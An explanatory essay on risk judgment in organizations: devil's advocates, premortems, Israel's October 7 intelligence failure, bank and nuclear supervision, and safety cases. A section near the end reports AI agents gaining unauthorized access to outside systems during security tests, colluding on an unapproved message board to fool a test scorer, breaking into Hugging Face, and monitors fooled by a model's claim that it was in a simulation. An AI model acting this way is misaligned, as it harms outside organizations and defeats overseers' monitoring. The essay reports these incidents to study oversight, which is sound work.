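The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere disagreement with assigned disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an early experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments from several others, all written in advance by the experimenters. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some sessions a third person also agreed. In others, that person argued for a high amount, using the same words whether the view was presented as sincere or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter.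 Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and noted which were the participants' own and which repeated someone else's.

The devil's advocate argued as well as the sincere dissenter but mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held, so the quality of the argument was not all that mattered. These people may have become more confident because they had heard the opposing argument and rebutted it.

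One possible explanation was that participants could only guess what the devil's advocate believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Some groups knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate agreed with it, and some did not know. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the groups' solutions. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate. Apparently the role itself weakens the argument, even when everyone knows that the advocate believes it.

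Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations. They studied the tendency of groups to look mainly for information that supports the option they already prefer. Some of their three-person groups started out unanimous, while others included someone who favored a different option, and some groups of each type used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent the one-sided search.

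Listeners have good reason to discount objections from an assigned devil's advocate. They can't change the mind of someone who is pretending, as Nemeth points out in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, so there is no real exchange. The advocate also has little reason to persist. An engineer who believes that a valve will stick looks up the maintenance records and raises the problem again next week, even if her colleagues are tired of hearing about it, whereas one whose manager told him to criticize the valve is finished once he has spoken. He may also prefer objections that his colleagues can answer, since he has to keep working with them.

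Still, a sincere dissenter is often unavailable or stays silent. Nemeth argues in the same interview that a majority gets much of its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to speak. If so, a devil's advocate who persuades nobody can still be useful, because a quiet colleague with a real objection no longer has to go first. A manager who knows of such a colleague would do better to put that person on the team, without the title of devil's advocate.

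### The premortem and its 30 percent

The premortem seems better suited to drawing out real doubts, since everyone is asked for objections, which makes it normal to have some. Klein describes a military software project in which one team member had said nothing until the premortem, then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers, it turned out, knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

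People who recommend premortems often cite a gain of 30 percent. Klein wrote that, according to 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by that much. In *The premortem*, Collins compared Klein's claim with the 1989 paper and found that they describe different results. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so a longer list may or may not include the danger that matters.

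Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu, using one of five procedures. Collins reports that the premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons. Confidence recovered most in the premortem group once the students thought of solutions. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found that confidence dropped sharply among 53 students who considered a plan for a university security breach, compared with students who imagined that the plan had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups did no better than individuals, so a person can probably do a premortem alone.

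Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. People are usually overconfident about plans, but these experiments could not measure whether the students' judgments became more accurate.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing risk judgment itself. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew which rare and damaging problems the original planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty rated the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible,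 made more effective changes to the plan, and were better at spotting the problems the original planners had missed. The study had at most about 25 teams, but it is the best evidence that any form of assigned opposition helps people find tail risks.

Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill and effort. A team could therefore list many reasons for failure and leave out its own mistakes. McDermott's closing question about what each person can do might counteract this, though it comes after the team has listed its reasons.

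A premortem also produces a list of a plan's faults. Miller and Rosenblum warn that in government this list can leak, that the plan's internal opponents can quote it, and that participants can use the exercise to water the plan down until it carries little risk and achieves little. They therefore held their own premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That may have made people franker, but an auditor would have no way to know that the meetings took place. An organization that requires premortems will probably want minutes, and people may speak more cautiously if they expect others to read them.

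### Israel's devil's advocates

Israeli military intelligence made disagreement a permanent assignment. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack that its intelligence officers had judged unlikely. The next year, according to Al Majalla, military intelligence set up a review department, on the advice of an inquiry, to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. People often call it the devil's advocate unit, or *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is true."

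On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, invaded southern Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas wanted quiet. The head of the army's devil's advocate unit had disputed this four times in the previous three weeks, according to a Channel 12 report covered in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made this case in papers sent to senior army and government decision-makers on September 21 and 26, at an annual strategy session on September 26, and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on September 27.

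This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had every reason to stress how clearly he had warned. He challenged the most important assumption in writing, to the people who could act, though as reported he did not predict a mass invasion or name a date.

The warnings changed little, and the unit's standing is one likely reason. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion piece, describes a team that had shrunk to a handful of people and whose two papers senior officials ignored. The unit's name may have hurt it too. A unit that exists to disagree will do so in quiet months as well as dangerous ones, so a busy general learns little from its disagreement alone and has to weigh the argument itself. Nemeth's results also suggest that speaking in a role may have weakened the officer's warnings,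 even though the officer seems to have been sincere.

However, sincerity alone would not have been enough. Around the same time, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior officers that a Hamas attack plan was no longer just on paper. The sergeant had evidence and had not been assigned to disagree, but failed to persuade a lieutenant colonel, who answered, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to the American research institute IDA.

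Leaders had also built a policy on the belief that Hamas was deterred. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* (Roll, 2025) traces much of this belief to the political leadership, which saw Hamas's rule in Gaza as a workable arrangement. Accepting the warning would have meant giving up the policy as well as the forecast. Stein (2024) argues that any explanation of the surprise should include worldviews and the priorities they create, as well as psychology and faults in the intelligence agencies. Roll adds that, unlike in 1973, no senior figure in 2023 spent months arguing for the opposite view. The commission that investigated the 1973 failure had wanted rival centers of analysis outside military intelligence, but those reforms mostly did not last.

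### From argument to action

Even when a counter-argument is correct and reaches the right people, nothing happens unless someone has to act on it. The devil's advocate unit could write to the whole leadership, but it commanded no troops and did not decide where Unit 8200 listened. The Cipher Brief reports that Unit 8200 had stopped collecting intelligence on Gaza at night and on weekends. Restoring that coverage for a month would have been a small precaution, even for a leader who thought the devil's advocate unit was probably wrong.

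A leader who questions the consensus himself can still miss the threat, as happened the night before the October 7 attack. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) draws on people close to the army's unpublished investigations. At 3:20 a.m. an aide phoned the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, to tell him that SIM cards belonging to Hamas's elite fighters had become active, but that intelligence officials were unanimous that nothing unusual was coming. Halevi wrote himself a note, "Do not think this is nothing," and listed what Hamas might be planning. He thought of a landing on a particular beach and a raid through a tunnel known to the army, and ordered reinforcements to both, but he did not think of a mass invasion. He and other commanders also wanted to avoid any visible move that might reveal how Israel knew about the SIM cards, so most of that night's orders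 concerned what not to do. Officers did not fully carry out even the few reinforcements he ordered.

Halevi had, in effect, done a hurried premortem by himself. He doubted the reassurance, but he based his idea of the danger on worries he already had, and he responded only to those.

The Israeli army has since proposed basing its readiness on what enemies are able to do instead of what analysts think they intend, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*. A skeptic would then no longer have to convince a general that Hamas wants war before troops go to the border. But enemies can do more than any army can guard against at once, so commanders will still have to judge which capabilities to prepare for.

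## What changes when supervisors look at outcomes instead of paperwork?

The Israeli officer who disputed his colleagues' view of Hamas could only write papers and hope that someone with power would act on them. Outside supervisors can intervene directly. A bank supervisor can make a bank raise capital, and a nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor. But supervisors feel the same pull toward paperwork as the people they supervise, so how well they use these powers depends much on what they choose to look at.

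### One problem, two findings

Suppose a bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and invests them in long-term, fixed-rate bonds. If interest rates rise, the bonds lose value, and depositors may leave for a better rate elsewhere. An examiner studying this risk finds that nobody has independently checked the model the bank uses to estimate its losses.

The examiner could write a process finding that tells the bank to check the model every year and adopt a policy on who does it. Or she could calculate the losses herself and write an outcome finding that a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would wipe out most of the bank's capital, so the bank must sell some bonds, protect itself against higher rates or raise money from shareholders. The bank can satisfy the process finding with a consultant's report and a new policy, and keep all its bonds. To satisfy the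 outcome finding, it has to change what it owns or convince the examiner that her estimate is wrong.

Examiners have good reasons to write the process finding anyway. A bank can't dispute that a report is missing, but its specialists can attack every assumption in an examiner's estimate of the loss. If rates then stay low, she will seem to have cost the bank money for nothing. Process findings are also useful, since a model that nobody has checked may understate the loss. They become a problem when the examiner writes them instead of estimating the loss.

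Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* collects unattributed remarks from people in and around bank supervision. One recalled a risk committee that tracked about 200 risks on a chart, with all but three marked green, and took this as a sign that nobody told the board about problems until the last minute. Another had seen banks fail because people overrode limits that had worked and produced the right alerts, much as Credit Suisse did with Archegos.

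### Judging a disaster that has not happened

Outcome-focused review has an obvious difficulty. The outcome that matters most is a disaster, and most organizations have never had one.

A refinery that has run for 20 years without a major explosion may be safe or lucky. If the chance of an explosion is *p* each year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of 20 quiet years is (1 − *p*)^20, which is still 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, 20 quiet years rule out only yearly risks above about 14 percent. As a rule of thumb, *n* quiet years rule out yearly risks above roughly 3/*n*. To show from the record alone that the yearly risk is below one in a thousand, a regulator would need about 3,000 quiet years, from one plant or many similar ones.

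The same problem affects AI models, which have much shorter records. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangers from AI, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not used the model for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of heavy use are good evidence against a fault that shows up often, but weaker evidence against one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

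Good results can also mislead. Another participant in the Starling Insights collection asks boards what they would do about a trader who broke every limit and lost $2 billion. They say they would fire him and call the police. If he had instead made $2 billion by breaking those limits, they propose a stern letter and a smaller bonus. A supervisor who judged the bank by its profits would make the same mistake. Since neither the absence of a disaster nor good results can show whether a risk is under control, supervisors use several other kinds of evidence.

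*Near misses* are events that would have become disasters if one more thing had gone wrong. They happen more often than disasters, and they are informative when they share a disaster's causes. The Texas City startups in which liquid rose above the gauge's range shared causes with the explosion there, whereas the cuts and falls counted in BP's injury rate mostly didn't. People also have to recognize a near miss as a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly.

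*Drills* test whether people and equipment can do what the plan promises. American nuclear plants, for example, have to defend against mock attacks. A drill can expose a locked door or a wrong phone number that no document review would find, but it only tests the response to dangers that someone has already imagined.

A reviewer can also *re-perform a sample of decisions* using the same evidence, ideally before seeing the original answers. Bank examiners do this when they pull a set of loan files, grade each loan and compare their grades with the bank's. If the bank's grades are consistently more lenient, its judgment is off, even if no borrower has defaulted yet. Outsiders can check AI developers' decisions in a similar way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used private data from the company to reconsider its conclusions about models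 that speed up AI research. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Finally, supervisors can *compare forecasts with results*. Many banks estimate a daily trading loss that they expect to exceed on only 1 percent of days, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced a scheme that lets a bank exceed its estimate up to four times a year without consequence. A bank that exceeds it five to nine times usually has to hold more capital, and at ten, supervisors presume that the model is wrong. Supervisors can therefore judge the model without arguing about its documentation. However, the test covers ordinary bad days, so a model can pass it while badly underestimating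 the loss that comes once in 30 years.

### How nuclear inspectors put a number on a fault

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined several of these substitutes in its Reactor Oversight Process, which it launched in 2000 after plant owners complained that the commission's earlier ratings were subjective and hard to predict. Plants report performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns every quarter, and the commission's inspectors, some of whom work at the plants full time, look for faults.

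When an inspector finds a fault in the equipment that protects the reactor, the commission doesn't stop at the rule the plant broke. It estimates how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core and gives the finding a color:

- green: by less than 1 in 1,000,000
- white: by between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000
- yellow: by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000
- red: by more than 1 in 10,000

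Suppose a backup pump was out of order for a month. A process review would record a missed maintenance date. The commission's analysts ask which other failures that month would have caused the core to overheat, and how likely they were. The same missed date could produce a green finding at a plant with three spare pumps and a yellow one at a plant with none. The colors determine how much extra inspection the plant gets and, in the worst case, whether it has to shut down.

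This is probably the most complete attempt by any regulator to supervise by risk instead of paperwork, but analysts can only calculate the effect of faults they know about. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the high-pressure water inside. The plant's indicators had been green, and the commission rated the problem red only after the hole was found.

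Regulators also had a chance to find the hole sooner. They suspected cracks in the lid's fittings and drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that the staff had informally set an unreasonably high burden of proof, as if they had to be certain of a safety problem before they could act.

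A scale like this can also stop distinguishing between plants. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2006 that about 97 percent of more than 4,000 inspection findings over five years were green. That may mean the plants were safe, but it also means an inspector who suspects something worse has to overcome a strong expectation of green.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had the imaginary bank's problem in an extreme form. It bought long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Rates then rose, and by the end of 2022 the bonds it planned to hold until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its shareholders' entire stake. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days, and the bank failed.

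Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank since 2017. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did find. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (quoted in Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

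When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Many were about how it measured and managed risk. In November 2022 examiners criticized how it modeled interest rate risk but still rated its exposure to that risk satisfactory. They planned to downgrade the rating, but the bank collapsed before they had done so.

In April 2022, when the bank's model showed too much interest rate risk, its managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would stay. This lowered the measured risk, but the bank still held the same bonds. The change might satisfy an examiner who checks whether the bank has updated and documented its assumptions, but it could not satisfy one who asks whether the bank could survive higher rates. Practicing emergency borrowing would also have helped. The bank counted on being able to borrow in an emergency, but it did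 not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and it couldn't move its collateral quickly enough when the run came.

The supervisors saw some of the danger but moved slowly, so asking better questions would not have been enough. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof before criticizing one, which recalls Davis-Besse. The review concluded that a shift in supervisory policy had "impeded effective supervision". *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, describes such conclusions as the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. They are also open to dispute because Barr favored tighter regulation than the predecessors whose policies he was criticizing, though the record of findings and ratings doesn't depend on his opinions.

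### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank was one of the most profitable banks in the world and never came close to failing, but its profits contributed to its problems. In August 2017, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability after a series of scandals. These included a lawsuit over tens of thousands of large cash deposits that the bank had reported late to Australia's financial intelligence agency.

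APRA appointed a panel of three people from outside the bank rather than using its ordinary examiners: John Laker, a former head of APRA, the company director Jillian Broadbent and the business professor Graeme Samuel. They began investigating in October 2017, according to APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*. The panel interviewed directors and staff, read what had gone to the board, and traced how the bank had dealt with particular problems. The bank plainly had a risk framework, and this work showed what people had done when the framework produced bad news. For instance, internal auditors had repeatedly reported serious weaknesses in the controls against money laundering, and the board's audit committee had not pressed hard enough to have them fixed.

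The panel's most quoted conclusion is that continued financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution", especially to non-financial risks. The Mandarin's *Morrison* reports that the panel also found complacency, slow reactions and a workplace so collegial that it left little room for constructive criticism. Banking Day adds unclear accountability, weak challenge by the board and a pay system that rewarded managers even when customers did badly.

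In response to these findings, APRA raised the bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion in May 2018. Unlike a fine, this left the money with the bank, but the bank had to finance more of its business with shareholders' funds, which cost more than borrowed funds. Its main capital ratio fell by 0.27 percentage points to 9.8 percent, according to *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*. The extra requirement was to stay until the bank had dealt with the panel's recommendations to APRA's satisfaction. APRA halved it in November 2020 and removed the rest in September 2022 (APRA, 2022).

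So a supervisor can examine something as vague as complacency and still impose a definite consequence. But the inquiry took place only after scandals had drawn attention to the faults, so it doesn't show that a panel could find them in a bank with a clean record. APRA also judged for itself whether the bank had improved. The bank had to work through the panel's 35 recommendations to get its capital back, which gave it a strong reason to produce whatever evidence would close them. Nobody has compared the bank's later losses or misconduct with those of a similar bank that had no such inquiry.

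### The American turn toward material financial risk

In the United States, supervisors have recently moved away from faults of the kind the Australian panel looked for. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, proposed new limits on their own examiners in October 2025 and made them final on August 27, 2026. In OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agencies argue that examiners and banks should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. They cite Silicon Valley Bank as a reason. The rule creates three levels of criticism:

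- An *unsafe or unsound practice* can lead to a formal order or a fine. The bank must have departed from generally accepted standards of prudence in a way that, if it continues, is likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Material harm that has already happened also counts.
- A *matter requiring attention* goes to the board, and the bank has to correct it. The same harm need only be reasonably expected under current or "reasonably foreseeable" conditions. An actual violation of banking law also qualifies, though the agencies intend to use this only for substantive violations.
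- A *supervisory observation* is a suggestion, which the bank may ignore.

The rule took effect on November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). It binds the OCC and the FDIC when they supervise banks. The Federal Reserve did not join but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2026). The FDIC is reviewing its outstanding findings from the old system and will close any it doesn't reissue as matters requiring attention.

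Supporters think examiners had stretched their discretion into areas that have little to do with a bank's health, a complaint that American Action Forum describes as longstanding. One of the 36 comments on the proposal claimed that a high percentage of findings concern nonfinancial risks and that bank employees spend more and more time meeting examiners' demands. The risk committee chairs likewise told Stulz and colleagues that they spend more than half their meetings on regulatory matters. If examiners drop minor process findings, a committee could have more time to ask what might make the bank fail.

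Critics answered that poor policies and procedures are often the first visible sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it didn't match their own experience as supervisors, but they published no test of it. Other critics warned that banks might cut back on controls to improve their financial results. The agencies said they expected banks to keep operating prudently.

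The most important criticism for tail risk concerns the word "likely". Some commenters pointed out that a supervisor who has to wait until harm is likely will often be too late, and that the word excludes dangers with a low probability and a high impact. The agencies kept the word and declined to attach a percentage to it, but said that the harm must be more than "speculative or merely possible". A tail risk is unlikely by definition, so the critics seem to be right about this part of the rule.

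In their reply, the agencies rely on the looser standard for matters requiring attention, under which a "reasonably foreseeable" condition need not be the most probable one. They argue that throughout 2022 examiners could have foreseen a large rise in interest rates and written up Silicon Valley Bank for its vulnerability to one. That's plausible, but the bank had bought most of its bonds by then, and the Federal Reserve started raising rates that March. Examiners would have needed to act in 2021, when a steep rise looked much more speculative. The rule also provides that a bank's failure to correct a matter requiring attention is not, in itself, an unsafe or unsound practice, even though the supervisors' greatest weakness at Silicon Valley Bank was in following up on what they had already found.

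The agencies make some allowance for rare events. They give the example of a bank with no workable plan for emergency funding, which might not harm its finances in normal times but could cause it to fail under stress, leaving the insurance fund with the loss. They also hold large, complex banks to a stricter standard, counting smaller harms as material.

The Commonwealth Bank case illustrates what the rule leaves out. American examiners could still have acted on the bank's late reports of cash deposits, because those broke the law. But before the violations came to light, a complacent board at a very profitable bank would probably have received no more than an observation. The American approach focuses on outcomes in that it directs examiners to what could hurt the bank, but it counts only financial harm and discourages them from treating a weak organization as a danger in itself. The rule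 has been in force for about a month, and Consumer Finance Monitor doubts that anyone can say yet whether it will change what examiners do.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have compared outcome-focused and process-focused supervision of similar organizations. The best studies look at the amount of supervision, which is easier to measure, and their results are encouraging.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) uses records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their hours. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors give extra time to the largest few banks in each one, so two banks of the same size can get different amounts of attention if one ranks higher in its district. The paper matches and compares such banks. Those that got more attention because of their rank held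 less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in industry downturns, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The top-ranked banks may differ from the others in ways that the matching missed, but this comparison is much better than one between closely watched banks and all others.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, examines a sudden loss of supervision. In 1983 the regulator of American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff quit instead of moving, and the office carried out far fewer examinations. The associations it oversaw then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The move is a good natural experiment because it had nothing to do with how risky those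 associations were. An oil slump later hit the same states, so the failures are harder to attribute to the loss of supervision than the risky lending that came before them.

Both studies address only the amount of supervision. Neither separates the time supervisors spend on loan files from the time they spend on policy manuals.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, comes closer to the question of judgment. It reports a randomized trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the same researchers had earlier run an experiment on how plants' auditors are chosen and paid. They roughly doubled inspections at half of the 960 industrial plants in the sample, chosen by lot, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random instead of where it thought best.

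The extra inspections led inspectors to cite more violations at the treated plants, but those plants were no more likely to face costly penalties and reduced their pollution only slightly. The regulator reserved its penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits seldom found one. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on the ones they suspected most. The researchers estimated that half of the plants got less than one such visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. They calculated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

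This is evidence that supervisors' judgment about where to look can be worth more than additional routine visits. It is the strongest support for outcome-focused review, but it is indirect. The threefold difference comes from a mathematical model fitted to the trial's results, not from a simple comparison of two groups of plants. The trial changed which plants inspectors visited and how often, but not the questions they asked on arrival. Inspectors can also measure a plant's emissions on any working day, whereas a bank collapse may happen once in a generation, so officials who are good at guessing which plant is dirty may not be good at guessing which bank will collapse. Even in Gujarat, the researchers thought that the regulator had poor information and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

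### Reviewing what AI models actually did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures. On that view, the remedy was to fix the setup, the equivalent of a process finding.

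In September Anthropic published a second assessment, which examined how the models behaved once the safeguard had failed. In one method, close to re-performing decisions, researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence in front of it and watched whether it acted differently. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation, conceding that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup.

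Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. Staff found it while gathering material for METR, so the prospect of an outside review had already helped. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also added tests for the behavior it had seen, strengthened its monitoring, better secured its test environments and set requirements for the outside partners who run such tests.

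In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, although their outputs correctly described the exercise as simulated. One set of new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst incident because they also accepted the model's account that it was in a simulation. A human supervisor who accepts a bank's explanation without looking at its bonds makes a similar error. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch the behavior.

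All this was Anthropic's assessment of its own models. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

Outsiders had already examined a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices without payment (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. It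 kept the right to redact, but the investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They asked what the agents did, why, and how they worked together. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. A review of OpenAI's safety procedures would not have produced these findings about behavior.

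But the agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions a supervisor would ask next: whether the company's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread, how well OpenAI had investigated it and whether the planned repairs would be effective. Nearly all the investigators' data came from the week of July 7 to 13, although OpenAI has described agents using such message boards since May and a compromise of its own systems that continued after July 13. OpenAI wrote in a separate report that the incident had no impact on customer data. The investigators had not seen that report before it was published, and checking it was outside their remit.

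Reviewers can have incidents too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered in July that models in its tests had taken unapproved actions against real people. It published an incident report and improved its security. In October it published an inquiry into how the models' failure to respect limits had contributed to the incident (AISI, 2026).

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most industries would call many of these near misses and value the chance to study them. METR now wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to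 run the models involved and study their training data. It cannot compel companies to disclose further cases.

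## Does a written argument for safety do better than a checklist?

METR could investigate the agents that broke into Hugging Face only after the break-in, and only because OpenAI gave it access. A safety case requires people who want to run something dangerous to explain beforehand why they think it is safe, and to convince someone who can refuse them. Writing the explanation should make them exercise risk judgment, and reading it should let others check that judgment. But people can also write a safety case the way they fill in a form. In 2006, fourteen people died in an aircraft that had a safety case.

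### Claim, argument and evidence

An operator filling out a checklist answers questions that someone else wrote. At a refinery, she might have to confirm that a tower has a high-level alarm and that a technician tested it this year. Once she has confirmed both, she is finished. To write a safety case, she would start with a *claim*, such as "liquid will not overflow from this tower during startup." She would then collect *evidence*, such as the alarm's test records, and write an *argument* explaining why the evidence supports the claim. A checklist leaves out the argument. A successful alarm test supports her claim only if someone is there to hear the alarm and it sounds early enough for them to act.

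A large safety case can contain hundreds of claims, each supported by smaller claims or, at the lowest level, by evidence. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree of boxes and arrows, using a scheme called Goal Structuring Notation.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) uses the British defense ministry's definition of a safety case, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The setting matters because an argument that holds for an aircraft on patrol over the sea may fail once crews start refueling it in midair. "Acceptably safe" has a legal meaning in Britain, which goes back to a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine. Operators must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and some risks are too high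 to accept no matter how much it would cost to reduce them.

A safety case regime also shifts the burden of proof to the operator. With a rulebook, the plant keeps running unless an inspector finds a broken rule. A safety case has to persuade the regulator that the plant is safe, so missing evidence counts against the operator. At Davis-Besse, regulators felt they had to prove that the reactor lid was unsound. Under a safety case regime, the owner would have had to show that it was sound.

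### Piper Alpha

British nuclear plants have needed safety cases since the years after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, but the idea spread mainly because of the disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On July 6, 1988, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening another pump failed, and the night shift, who did not know the valve was missing, started the first one. Flammable liquid leaked past the plate and exploded. The fire then burst the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to nearby platforms, and 167 people died.

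Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. The night shift should have learned about the valve through Occidental's permit system, but staff had grown careless in using the system. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the accident, and Cullen considered the visit too superficial to test how well the company managed safety. Occidental's managers had also been warned that a long fire on the gas pipelines would be disastrous, but they thought such a fire too unlikely to plan for.

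Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case. It had to show that the operator had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform, and that the crew would have somewhere to shelter and a way to escape. Regulations made this law in 1992. An operator in British waters now needs a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

According to Sujan and colleagues, Cullen intended the safety case first to assure the operators themselves that they had looked for the dangers systematically, and second to meet regulatory requirements.

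### An argument for continuing to train an AI model

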